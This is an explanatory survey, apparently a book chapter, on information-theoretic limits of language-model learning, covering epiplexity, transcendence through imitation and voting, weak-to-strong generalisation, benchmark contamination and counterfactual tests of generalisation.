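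For a language model, X is some fact about the world, Y is the training data and Z is the trained model. The inequality means that the model cannot contain more information about the fact than its training data does. Random numbers used in training or sampling don't change this, because they are independent of the fact. For example, if nothing in the data bears on the mass of a particular asteroid, no model trained on that data can work it out, even with more computation.

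This limit is real, and it applies to the thought experiment about a model trained only on science from before Newton. Such a model would have no precise measurements of Mercury's orbit, which later helped physicists choose general relativity over Newton's theory. It might write down Einstein's equations as one possibility among many, but it would lack the data to show that they describe our universe better than their rivals.

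The limit applies to the data as a whole, though, not to each contributor. Suppose a second person writes a note that the key is in an odd-numbered drawer. Each writer may know only 1 bit, but a reader of both notes has 2 bits and can narrow the search to two drawers. The inequality allows a model to have more information than any one of its sources, but not more than all of them combined.

The inequality also places no limit on working out what the data already imply. Whether a given 600-digit number is prime follows from the rules of arithmetic, so someone with unlimited time to calculate would have no uncertainty about it, and the mutual information on both sides of the inequality is zero. Likewise, deriving a theorem from known axioms adds no information in this sense, even if it takes mathematicians centuries. This includes the fluid-flow proof of 2026.

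Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, have a neat example of how computation can help when the data stay the same. Take 1,024 boxes, one of which contains a coin. The full row of boxes settles where the coin is, which is worth 10 bits. Someone who has time to open only b of the n boxes gets, on average,

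$$\log_2 n-\frac{n-b}{n}\log_2(n-b)$$

bits. Opening 512 boxes gives 5.5 bits, and opening all of them gives 10. The contents of the boxes never change. The searcher with more time simply gets more out of them. Since no real learner has unlimited time, the inequality gives a maximum that may be very far above anything people or models have reached.

### Epiplexity

AlphaZero learned superhuman chess from a short set of rules and a short training program, without any human games. Ordinary information theory implies that its many megabytes of learned parameters contain almost no information, because anyone with unlimited computing power could regenerate them from the rules and the program. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) think this overlooks what AlphaZero learned, and in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* they propose a measure of information for learners with limited computation.

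Their starting point is that a program can describe data in two parts: a model of the regularities, and a list of the details that the model fails to predict. Among all the models P that run within a time limit T, they pick the one that makes the total description shortest:

$$P^*=\underset{P\in\mathcal{P}_T}{\arg\min}\left\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

Here |P| is the length of the model in bits. The epiplexity of the data is the length of the winning model, |P*|, and measures how much structure a learner with that much time can extract. The length of the rest of the description is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that learner.

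A long list of passwords has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because there's nothing to learn from it. The sequence 010101… is low in both. Working code and photographs of animals have high epiplexity because they contain a lot of structure. The split between entropy and epiplexity also depends on the learner's computing power. A good pseudorandom number generator can stretch a secret 128-bit seed into a million bits. With unlimited time, someone could recover the seed and reproduce the sequence, but to any practical observer it looks like noise.

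Finzi and colleagues use the measure to explain three cases in which experience seems to contradict a true theorem.

The first is that a fixed calculation cannot add information to its input. They tested this with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a rule sets each cell's new state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to take a random row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later. The three rules they used are about equally simple to write down, but training on their output gave very different results.

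| Rule | What the model's loss did | Remaining randomness | Structure learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | fell quickly, then stopped | low | low |
| 30 | barely moved | high | low |
| 54 | kept falling slowly | medium | high |

So a calculation can turn random input into data with a lot to learn, and whether it does depends on the calculation.

The second paradox concerns the order of the data. In the standard theory, learning X and then Y gives exactly as much information as learning Y and then X. This is false for a learner with limited time. The page of prime products, for example, is easy to predict if the primes come first and extremely hard if the product does. Finzi and colleagues also trained models on chess games in two formats. In one, the moves came first and the final position last, so the model could find the position just by tracking the moves. In the other, the position came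 first, and the model had to infer the moves that might have led to it. The second format had a higher loss but also higher epiplexity. Models trained on it went on to do as well as the others at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

The third paradox bears most directly on the imitation argument. Predicting text can require work that writing it didn't, even though the best possible fit to a set of data is the process that generated it, so it seems that a model can't learn anything that process doesn't contain. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has given the example of a murder mystery. To predict the name the detective announces at the end, a model has to solve the crime from the clues. The author never had to, and may have chosen the murderer first and then invented the clues.

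An experiment with random sequences shows the same thing in a setting where the answer is known. A program made up a table of how likely each of eight symbols was to follow each of the others. It gave the model part of the table, then a sequence of 512 symbols generated from the whole table. To predict well, the model had to use the part it was given and estimate the rest from the sequence so far. The trained model matched the loss of a predictor that does both, so it had learned to estimate the missing part, a skill the program never used because it had the full table.

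Conway's Game of Life shows how this can happen on a larger scale. On a grid of cells, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. These rules produce stable blocks, blinking patterns and "gliders" that travel across the grid. Observers with enough computing power can find the position after 1,000 steps by applying the rules 1,000 times. Otherwise, they have to learn what the patterns are, how fast they move and what happens when they collide. A description of all that is much longer than the rules, so an observer with less computing power needs a richer model of the game than the process that produces it.

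Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life fits their formal definition of this effect, but they found the effect with rule 54. As they increased the computation, models that directly predicted the final row learned more and more structure. Past a certain amount of computation, a model that worked through the intermediate steps suddenly did better, and the measured structure dropped sharply. That model had probably found the simple rule, so it no longer needed the elaborate shortcuts.

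Nobody can search every possible program for the shortest one, so in practice they estimate epiplexity from the curve of a model's loss during training. The estimate is the area between the curve and its final level:

$$|P|\approx\sum_{i}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)}-\log_2\frac{1}{P_{\text{final}}(Z_i)}\right)$$

Here Z with a subscript is a piece of training data, and P with the same subscript is the model just before it trains on that piece. Suppose a model reads four batches of 1,000 tokens, and its loss on them is 8, 5, 4 and 4 bits per token. If the final model's loss would be 4 bits per token on every batch, the area is 4,000 + 1,000 = 5,000 bits of structure, and the other 16,000 bits are randomness. The area is zero for pure noise, because the loss never falls, and small for very simple data, because the loss falls almost at once.

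This shortcut is not rigorous. A stricter method trains a second model on the first one's output and adds up the differences between them. It usually gives a figure several times smaller, but both methods rank data by amount of structure in mostly the same order. With equal numbers of tokens, web text had the most structure, followed by chess games. Small photographs had the least, and over 99 percent of their information was random detail.

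Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that a model will do well on a particular new task. Epiplexity measures how much structure a model has absorbed, and that structure may be useless for the task. Most of the experiments use small artificial worlds whose rules the experimenters chose. They are enough to refute the claim that a model can never learn more than its source contains, but they don't show how often a model trained on human text does so. Nobody can write down the process that generated human text and compare it with what the model learned.

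### Copying yourself is not improvement

Zenil and colleagues make a more careful case for a limit than either of the traditional arguments. They accept that the data-processing inequality can't be used to predict what each method will find in a given set of data. They argue against the idea that a model could become ever more intelligent just by generating text and training on it.

Their central argument reuses the identity from the beginning of this section. A new model trained to match an old model's output reaches its lowest possible loss by copying the old model exactly. In the example of the sum, if the old model is right 90 percent of the time, then 90 percent of the training data it produces are right, and its ideal successor is also right 90 percent of the time. Sampling errors will make a real successor slightly different, but there's no reason for the difference to be an improvement.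 (Repeated copying can also cause model collapse, which a later section covers.) The successor can get better only if something distinguishes good output from bad.

A model's output can be tested without a person. A chess program that plays against itself has the rules and the result of each game. A model that writes proofs can submit them to a proof checker, and one that rewrites a program can measure whether the new version runs faster. Zenil and colleagues count all of these as legitimate routes to improvement, even if no human wrote any of the training data. They rule out a system whose only test of its output is whether it agrees with itself.

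They illustrate this with 48 hidden rules, each of which generates a string of ones and zeros. A search program received the first eight bits, guessed the rule, and then had 14 rounds to improve its guess. When it used its own predictions as new evidence, its final guesses predicted later bits with 54 percent accuracy, about the same as tossing a coin, and it identified 2 percent of the rules. When it received one true bit per round at a random position, it reached 99 percent accuracy and identified 88 percent of the rules. Choosing the most informative position each time raised both figures to 100 percent. The program's guesses agreed perfectly with the evidence it had used in all three cases, so that agreement did not indicate whether the guesses were improving.

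The data-processing inequality already predicts most of the gap, since the successful versions received 14 bits of the true answer and the unsuccessful one received none. A proof checker gives a model much less help, because it only accepts or rejects what the model proposes.

In another test, the evidence stayed fixed at 16 bits while the program searched through longer and longer candidate rules. The best version predicted the next 64 bits with 75 percent accuracy, compared with 54 percent for a small neural network trained on the same 16 bits. This supports the point about the boxes, that more searching can extract more from the same evidence. But the search program had a list of 11,250 possible rules that included the right one, and the network had no such list.

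### The 26 language models

The paper's title refers to a different dispute, about whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction. This is an idealised method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. No computer can carry it out exactly. If language models do approximate it, as some researchers have argued, that would be a reason to expect very general intelligence from next-token prediction alone.

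To test this, Zenil and colleagues built a small version out of 177,591 simple programs that print sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. They recorded the probabilities that 26 versions of open language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, gave to each next digit. For comparison, they used the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, a basic method that predicts the next digit from how often each digit has appeared so far. On any sequence, a predictor that blends many methods and gives this one a weight of 10 percent does at most log₂(1/0.10), or 3.32 bits, worse than this method alone.

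All 26 models fell further behind than that. On each model's worst 24-digit sequence, the deficit was 4.5 bits for the best model, 36.5 for the median and 128 for the worst. A deficit of 36.5 bits means the model gave the actual sequence a probability about 100 billion times smaller than simple counting did. In tests of 256 digits, the three models closest to the limit settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, while three others kept falling further behind.

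These results are good evidence that the models, used this way, don't behave like that particular blend, but they are much weaker evidence about a ceiling. The limit of 3.32 bits depends on the 10 percent weight, and a blend that gave the counting method a smaller weight could fall as far behind as the best three models did. The test discarded the probability that models assigned to anything other than the three digits, which was up to 83 percent for one model. Some of the other measurements changed a lot when the digits had spaces between them. The models also had to predict each digit immediately, without reasoning in words or writing a program. Most importantly, a model could fall short of an ideal that no computer can reach and still be far better than humans, who would probably do badly at this test too.

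Zenil and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They don't claim that a neural network could never learn this kind of induction, and they exempt some of the strongest current systems, including Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra models, which they regard as no longer purely statistical. Their conclusion concerns only what next-token prediction guarantees by itself, and the best models of 2026 rely on much more than next-token prediction.

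### When a training loop is closed

If improvement depends on outside checks, it would help to know exactly what counts as one. Li and colleagues offer a criterion for synthetic data, by which they mean any training signal that comes from an automated process. Let X be the thing the model should learn about, D the data and S any further signal that affects training, such as the verdicts of a test suite. A pipeline is information-closed if the trained model depends on X only through D. It is information-open if

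$$I(X;S\mid D)>0$$

which means that the signal carries information about X that the data don't. For a model that trains in repeated rounds, with Z as the model's state, the data-processing inequality then becomes

$$I(X;Z_{t+1})\le I(X;Z_t)+I(X;S\mid Z_t)$$

Without an outside signal, the last term is zero, so the model's information about X cannot grow. With one, that information can grow by at most what the signal adds. An open pipeline can still fail to gain information about X, because the inequality gives only a maximum.

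Li and colleagues trained a model in a closed loop to judge whether answers met a user's requirements. The model inferred the requirements itself and learned from its own earlier judgements. It became harsher with each round until it rejected nearly everything, although the answers it was judging had not changed. Each criticism still looked reasonable on its own, so the problem was hard to see from inside the loop.

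An unreliable judge can still be useful if its errors aren't systematic. In another of their projects, a model scored 1,000 answers 16 times each against lists of requirements, and gave fully consistent verdicts on only 24 percent of the answers. Training with this judge still worked well, because random errors tend to cancel out. Systematic errors are worse, as happened when they trained a different judge on correct solutions from one family of models and incorrect solutions from another. It learned to recognise the first family's longer, more detailed style instead of checking the mathematics.

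The criterion is less useful for predicting how well a model will perform, because a model can hold information that it doesn't use. The model that gets a sum right 90 percent of the time already has what it needs to be right every time. If it answers the question many times and trains on its most common answer, its accuracy goes up without any outside signal. Closed loops often do get worse in practice, as Li and colleagues expect, but the inequality doesn't imply that scores must fall.

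### Where the two sides agree

The criterion also has a problem with mathematics. A proof checker is a short program that applies known rules. If the training data already contain those rules, someone with unlimited computing power could predict every verdict, so the verdicts would add no information. Taken literally, the criterion would class a system like AlphaProof as closed, even though Li and colleagues list it as a success. The verdicts add information for the model only because it hasn't done the calculation. To explain the case they care about most, Li and colleagues need a measure that accounts for limited computation, and epiplexity is an attempt at one.

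That leaves little disagreement about what a model can do. Finzi and colleagues say that computation creates information, while Zenil and colleagues say that it makes existing information accessible. Both descriptions fit AlphaZero, because the first group defines information relative to a learner with limited time and the second uses the standard definition. Both groups accept that a model can find consequences of its data that no person has found, but neither thinks that it can work out a fact about the world that its data don't bear on.

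They differ more in what they expect to be hard. Finzi and colleagues are interested in choosing and arranging data so that a model learns more from it. Zenil and colleagues think the bottleneck is forming explicit theories and testing them, and Li and colleagues likewise expect progress to be fastest where reliable checks exist. In mathematics, the axioms already imply every theorem anyone could prove from them, so a model could in principle go very far without new data. But in medicine, the effect of a new drug on patients may not follow from anything people have measured so far. Nobody knows how much undiscovered biology or economics is implicit in published data, and none of these theorems provides a way to estimate it.

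## Can a model that only imitates beat everyone it imitates?

A model that has learned only by imitating people can do better than the best of them if those people make different mistakes and the model always gives its most likely answer. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) named this effect in *Transcendence* and proved when it can and cannot happen.

### Averages and votes

Suppose that k experts all answer the same kind of question, such as what to play in a chess position. Expert i gives answer y to question x with probability f_i(y|x). Each answer earns a reward, say 1 for the best move and 0 for any other, and R(f) is the average reward of f over a set of test questions. The model, written f with a hat, learns from the experts' pooled answers and never sees the rewards. Transcendence means that

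$$R(\hat f)>\max_i R(f_i)$$

Zhang and colleagues give the model unlimited data and let it fit any function. If every expert answers each question equally often, the best fit is the exact average of the experts. The reward of an average is the average of the rewards, so

$$R(\hat f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\le\max_i R(f_i)$$

If three players find the best move 30, 40 and 50 percent of the time, a model that samples from their average finds it 40 percent of the time and can never find it more often than the best player does.

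Lowering the sampling temperature makes the model choose the most popular move more often. The standard method raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose 40 percent of players choose the best move in a position and six other moves get 10 percent each. At T = 1, the model plays the best move 40 percent of the time. At T = 0.5, the best move has a weight of 0.4², or 0.16, and each of the others has 0.1², or 0.01. The best move's share is then 0.16/0.22, or about 73 percent. As T approaches zero, that share approaches 100 percent. Sampling at low temperature therefore works like a vote in which the most popular move wins, even without a majority.

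A vote fails when the voters share a mistake. In another position, 50 percent of players might make the same tempting blunder, while 40 percent find the best move and 10 percent play something else. Lowering the temperature makes the model worse in this position.

| Temperature | Chance of the best move, scattered errors | Chance of the best move, shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 38% |
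| 0.25 | 98% | 29% |
| near 0 | 100% | 0% |

In any single position, the model can at most tie with the players who always find the best move there. It overtakes them across many positions because players make mistakes in different positions, and the most common move is right more often than any one player's move.

The paper's formal definition differs from the standard rule by giving each answer a weight of e^(P(y)/T). At T = 0.5, this would choose the best move in the first position only 23 percent of the time. Both rules pick the most likely answer as T approaches zero, and the theorems depend only on that limit. The main theorem is that a model beats its best expert at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if it would beat that expert by always choosing its most likely answer.

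A model can outperform the expert it imitates even when it learns from only one. For example, a player might pick one of ten moves at random 90 percent of the time and play the best move the rest of the time. Overall, this player makes the best move 19 percent of the time and each of the others 9 percent of the time, so a model that always copies the player's most common move always plays the best one.

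Experts can also make up for each other's weaknesses. Suppose one player has mastered openings and another has mastered endgames, and each picks at random from ten moves in the other phase. On a test with equal numbers of opening and endgame positions, each finds the best move 55 percent of the time. In every position, the best move makes up 55 percent of the pooled data and each of the others makes up 5 percent, so the most common move is always the best one.

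### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory with games from Lichess, a free chess website. They made three training sets from about a billion games, limited to players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively, and trained a model with 50 million parameters on each. The training data represented each game as a string of characters, with no board, no rules and no information about the quality of a move except the final result. Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish. A model lost the game if it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move.

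At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. For the 1000 model, this is a big improvement, because a player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95 percent. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed the maximum rating in its training data.

Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. In 100 games by the 1000 model, the low temperature improved its estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 points in some. At the low temperature, the model chose Stockfish's top move 30 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent at a temperature of 1. This fits the idea that weak players usually make reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders, which a vote removes.

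Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of the 1500 model to a lack of variety in its training data. They compared the training sets on positions that came up more than 100 times and found that players' choices varied less as the rating cap rose. A player rated 1000 may be roughly a 1500 player who makes extra random blunders, so a vote among such players produces 1500-level chess. Players rated 1500 may mostly overlook the same things, which a vote can't fix.

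This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. It comes from three training sets, and none of the models clearly exceeded 1500. That may be the limit for a model of this size that plays from a string of characters. Training a larger model on the same games would help distinguish between the two explanations.

Lower temperatures also improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. That experiment didn't compare the models with the people who wrote their training data, so it isn't a test of transcendence. Zhang and colleagues also caution that removing errors isn't evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

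### Denoising, selection and generalisation

Voting is one of several ways an imitator can outperform everyone it imitates. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, describes five, including combining the knowledge of different specialists. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, group the possibilities into three modes: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalisation. They tested each in an artificial world where they controlled what every expert knew.

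To build this world, Abreu and colleagues took a network of real facts, with about 25,000 entities and 54,500 links, and had a language model replace the names with invented ones, so no model could have learned the facts in pretraining. For example, Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, where the head of government is Morrathis Voidstrider. Each simulated expert had its own version of the network and wrote short paragraphs from it. They then fine-tuned a language model on the paragraphs and counted how many of the true facts it could complete.

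Denoising is the voting effect from the chess experiment. Each of 100 experts knew a random 20 percent of the facts and held a false belief about each of the others. The model completed over 80 percent of the facts correctly when it always gave its most likely answer, but stayed close to 20 percent at a temperature of 1. On a typical fact, about 20 experts agree on the truth and the other 80 are spread across many false answers, so the correct answer can be the most common one even when only a fairly small minority knows it.

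In real life, people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions. Selection can still work if the people who know a subject write more about it. For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model that exactly reproduces the mixture can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\,(g(a|x)-g(b|x))\big]>0$$

Here r is an expert's expected reward on question x, and g is the share of the text about x that the expert wrote. In other words, experts who write more about a question must also tend to answer it better.

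Suppose a lawyer gets 90 percent of legal questions right and 30 percent of cryptography questions, while a cryptographer has the opposite scores. Each gets 60 percent on an equal mix of the two. If each writes 80 percent of the text on their own subject and the other writes the rest, a model that samples from the mixture of their answers gets 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30, or 78 percent, even without a low temperature. The earlier proof about averages doesn't apply, because it assumed that all experts answer each question equally often. If the lawyer and the cryptographer did that, the model would get 60 percent.

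To test selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and made each expert more accurate in some clusters than in others. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1 percent of the facts. It did worse when the experts wrote more about things they didn't know. Cunningham points out that on conspiracy theories, partisan politics and pseudoscience, the people who talk most can be the least accurate. In 2023, when GPT-4 was asked about Virgos, it listed their supposed character traits as facts.

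A model trained on the moves of both experts and beginners may imitate the beginners. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2 in *Playing Dumb*. This chess model takes a player's rating as an input and predicts that player's move, mistakes included. They chose positions in which the model blundered at low ratings but found the best move at high ones. At every rating, simple classifiers could detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece, in the model's internal state with about 96 percent accuracy. Retraining only the output layer raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating band from 14.4 to 82.8 percent. Maia-2 had also learned from strong players, so this is not transcendence, but it shows that a model imitating a weak player can encode much more about chess than its moves suggest.

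Cunningham distinguishes two standards for beating the people a model imitates. The model can score higher overall than any one person, or it can answer each question better than the person who answered it best. Selection can meet only the first, because at best it repeats a right answer that someone already gave.

A model could beat every expert it imitates if it generalises by combining facts known to different experts. For example, one expert may know that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss and another may know who governs Galadron Abyss, but neither can name the head of government of the place where Glimmerhold died. In an experiment by Abreu and colleagues, each expert knew one cluster of facts and made no mistakes. The researchers trained a model with a billion parameters on paragraphs of single facts, along with 80,000 two-step facts that an individual expert could have worked out.

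The model then correctly completed 34 percent of the two-step facts that no expert could have known. Always guessing the most common name of the right type would have scored 20 percent. Wording the single facts in more varied ways raised the score to 37 percent, but doing the same for the two-step facts made no difference. The model knew nearly all the single facts, so most of its errors came from failing to combine them.

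When the model could write the intermediate name before answering, it got over 60 percent right. Abreu and colleagues point out that this reduces the problem to selection, because each of the two steps is known to some expert. But this hardly matters to a user, since no expert could have given the final answer.

They also argue on theoretical grounds that models should learn to combine facts. A model can memorise every two-step fact separately, or store the single facts and a rule for chaining them. With enough two-step examples, the second option takes less space, so a learner biased toward simple solutions should adopt it. The 80,000 two-step examples, against only 54,500 single facts, seem to be enough unless the rule is very complex. The model still failed on about two thirds of the new combinations, so simplicity is at best a weak guide to what a model learns in training.

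Differences between people's mistakes help a model that votes, but differences between their methods can make a model need far more data to learn. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), a transformer learned from worked solutions to tell whether a fixed set of k bits, out of 100, contained an odd or even number of ones. When every solution took the steps in the same order, the number of examples the model needed to reach 95 percent accuracy hardly depended on k. When the solutions came from several thinkers who used different orders, that number grew almost in proportion to k.

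### Learning from a weaker teacher

Before this work on transcendence, OpenAI researchers had studied a related effect called weak-to-strong generalisation. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people might supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model to stand in for the people. They fine-tuned it on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger base model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. To measure success, they calculated how much of the gap the student closed:

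$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the score of the same student after training on correct answers. In one image-recognition test, the teacher's accuracy was 56.6 percent, the student's was 64.2 percent and the ceiling was 74.9 percent. The student therefore closed 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap between the teacher and the ceiling, or about 42 percent.

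When trained by a teacher at roughly the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically closed about half the gap on 22 language tasks. It closed nearly 80 percent when the training also encouraged it to be confident in its own answers. On chess puzzles, the share closed ranged from near zero with the smallest teachers to above 40 percent when teacher and student were closer in ability. On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the share was usually about 10 percent.

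As in the chess database, the pattern of mistakes mattered a lot. When Burns and colleagues made labels wrong at random, students learned the underlying task and became much more accurate than the labels, but they also learned the errors when those were easy to predict. In an extreme version, every question included the teacher's label, so the student could repeat it. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would close none of the gap, and these students closed 0.2 percent of it on average, compared with about 20 percent without the label.

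GPT-4's success does not count as transcendence, though, because the model had already learned from people far better at these tasks than its teacher. The teacher's weak labels mainly showed it which task to do.

Much of a student model's lead over its teacher can exist before any teaching, as a later experiment shows. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used a small Qwen model that scored 52.6 percent on a group of multiple-choice tests to teach a larger one that already scored 79.4 percent. After training on the small model's labels, the student scored 86.0 percent, while correct labels would have brought it to 87.0 percent.

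Across eight students, training on unfiltered weak labels produced between 12 and 91 percent of the improvement that correct labels produced. These figures measure improvement over the student's own score, so they aren't comparable with those of Burns and colleagues. Uzunoğlu and colleagues then trained a small network to estimate from the teacher's internal state whether each label was correct, and kept only the most trustworthy labels. This raised the range to between 93 and 114 percent. They had trained the network on correct answers to a different test, so the method still needed some reliable supervision.

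Wen, Qiu and colleagues report less encouraging results in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Two of them spent a week tuning four earlier methods on small models, and the best closed only 23 percent of the gap in predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude then found a method that closed 97 percent. But when the team tried another of the agents' best methods in Anthropic's production training, the improvement was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from noise.

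Theorists can partly explain how a student model outperforms its teacher. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) shows that the student's gain over its teacher roughly equals the amount by which the two disagree. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) prove that a small network with plenty of data can correct its teacher's labels early in training, but that too much training can undo the improvement. Burns and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in some of their larger models.

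*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a student model trained briefly on weak labels doesn't converge on the truth even with unlimited data. Both its original training data and the new labels have systematic errors, and in general no mixture of the two cancels them.

### Errors that everyone shares

Suppose three people estimate a distance as 103, 105 and 107 kilometres. If the true distance is 105, their errors are −2, 0 and 2. If it is 95, their errors are 8, 10 and 12. The estimates are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from them alone whether the true distance is 105 or 95.

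Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a general version of this for models that learn from several weak teachers. Disagreements between the teachers show how their errors differ, but not what error they share. In one example, a student does better than its teacher in one possible world and worse in another, although the unlabelled data are identical in both. The student needs some correct answers from outside to tell which world it is in. Voting doesn't correct a shared error either, and neither does adding more people who make the same mistake.

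A model might still avoid a shared error if its training data contain evidence against that error. Cunningham imagines a language model trained on astronomical records that contain a pattern no scientist has noticed. If a user asks where Venus will be on 16 June, the model should answer as a scientist would, without using the pattern. If the user gives it the start of an observation record for that date, it might use the pattern and make a better prediction. Cunningham knew of no clear example of a language model doing this.

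Abreu and colleagues' framework excludes skill discovery, in which a model develops an ability that none of its sources had. AlphaZero discovered new strategies by playing against itself, but it learned from the results of its games rather than by imitating anyone.

The data-processing inequality still applies. If the experts' paragraphs held no clue to where Glimmerhold died, a model trained on them could only guess.

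## How far do models generalise beyond their training data?

The best models of 2026 can solve many problems that aren't in their training data, mostly by combining methods that are. Earlier models often failed when researchers changed a small detail of a familiar task, and some of those failures have since disappeared. There is much less evidence that a model can come up with a concept nobody has written about.

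### Recalling, adapting, composing and inventing

Suppose a user asks for code that sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbouring items. A model can recall this algorithm, bubble sort, because it appears in thousands of tutorials. If the user wants a list of Icelandic names sorted in reverse order of the father's name, the model has to adapt the solution it recalls.

A program that plans a sailing trip across a bay full of sandbanks has to combine a standard method for finding the shortest route with a standard formula for predicting tides, because a sandbank that blocks the way at noon may be deep under water by six. Textbooks cover both, but perhaps nobody has combined them in this way.

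Generalising is hardest when the training data lack the concept a model needs. In 1959 Tony Hoare invented quicksort, which sorts a list by picking one item, putting everything smaller on one side of it and everything larger on the other, and then doing the same with each side. A model trained only on earlier programs would have to invent the method. Using quicksort after reading an explanation in the prompt would be much easier, and tests of unfamiliar concepts usually provide such an explanation.

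These cases have no sharp boundary between them. Programmers in 1958 already knew how to compare, split and repeat, so one could call quicksort a new combination of known parts. Companies also rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can seldom be certain that it doesn't contain a given solution.

### How test questions get into training data

Researchers often publish their tests, and other people discuss the questions online and post worked solutions. Companies that gather training data from the web collect this text too. A model may therefore be tested on a question that was in its training data along with the answer, and get credit for solving a problem when it only reproduced a memorised solution. Companies can remove exact copies from their data, but translated or reworded questions are harder to find.

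One way to measure the effect is to test models on new questions that closely match the old ones. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) cites work by Hugh Zhang and others, who compared models' accuracy on GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, with their accuracy on a new set called GSM1k. Some models' accuracy was up to 8 percent lower on the new problems. The paper also cites Gupta and others, who lowered models' scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test by up to 13 percent by changing only the order of the answers.

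The most direct protection is to keep the questions secret. Poetiq, which builds systems on top of other companies' models, noticed that many of those models do significantly worse on semi-private questions than on public ones (The Decoder, *the arc benchmarks fall marks another casualty of relentless ai optimization*).

LiveCodeBench, a programming test, keeps adding new problems, so researchers can test a model on those that appeared after its training. Each batch is useful only for a time, because later models may have trained on it. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming problems that people wrote for real software projects without taking them from existing or solved code.

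### Familiar tasks with a changed rule

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed a rule in each of 11 familiar tasks to separate general skill from memory. For example, 57 + 38 is 95 in ordinary addition but 106 in base 9, which has no digit for nine. The solver adds 7 and 8, which makes one nine and six ones, then writes 6 and carries 1. Next, 5 + 3 + 1 makes nine, which is written as 10 in base 9. A model that has learned how to carry should do about as well in either base.

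A model could also fail because it hadn't understood the new rule. Wu and colleagues checked for this with simpler questions, such as which number comes after 28 in base 9 (it's 30). Another task used ThonPy, an invented language identical to Python except that it numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, so `["a","b","c"][1]` gives "b" in Python but "a" in ThonPy.

GPT-4 and the other models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, but consistently and substantially worse than on the originals. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on methods that worked only under the usual rules. Base 9 and counting from 1 are both old ideas, so the models were failing to adapt to familiar ideas, which is the easiest kind of generalisation. People are also slower in base 9, but someone who can carry in base 10 could do it on paper, given time.

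Mirzadeh and others at Apple found a similar weakness in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned school mathematics problems into templates and generated new versions with different names and numbers. Scores usually fell when only the numbers changed. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered accuracy more, by up to 65 percent. One problem about counting kiwis mentioned that five of them were a bit smaller than average, and some models subtracted five.

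These results are for models from 2023 and 2024. A rule change as small as ThonPy's is no longer a difficult test for the best models of 2026. When it could run its code, GPT-5.4, from early 2026, solved almost every problem in four languages far stranger than ThonPy.

### Problems with many steps

Composition is harder than adaptation because a model has to find the right parts, put them in order and carry out every step correctly. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested composition with long multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about picking numbers from a list. GPT-4 got only 59 percent of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right.

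Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes in its training data, but failed on larger ones. The result was the same when they trained it on solutions that spelled out every step, and when they trained it for much longer, at a cost of $50,000 for one run.

The models' wrong answers to multiplication problems were often partly right. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so a model can learn to predict it without doing the rest of the multiplication. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models matched fragments of calculations from their training data instead of learning the general procedure. They also argued that small errors would build up over long chains of steps, so the limit might be inherent in this kind of model.

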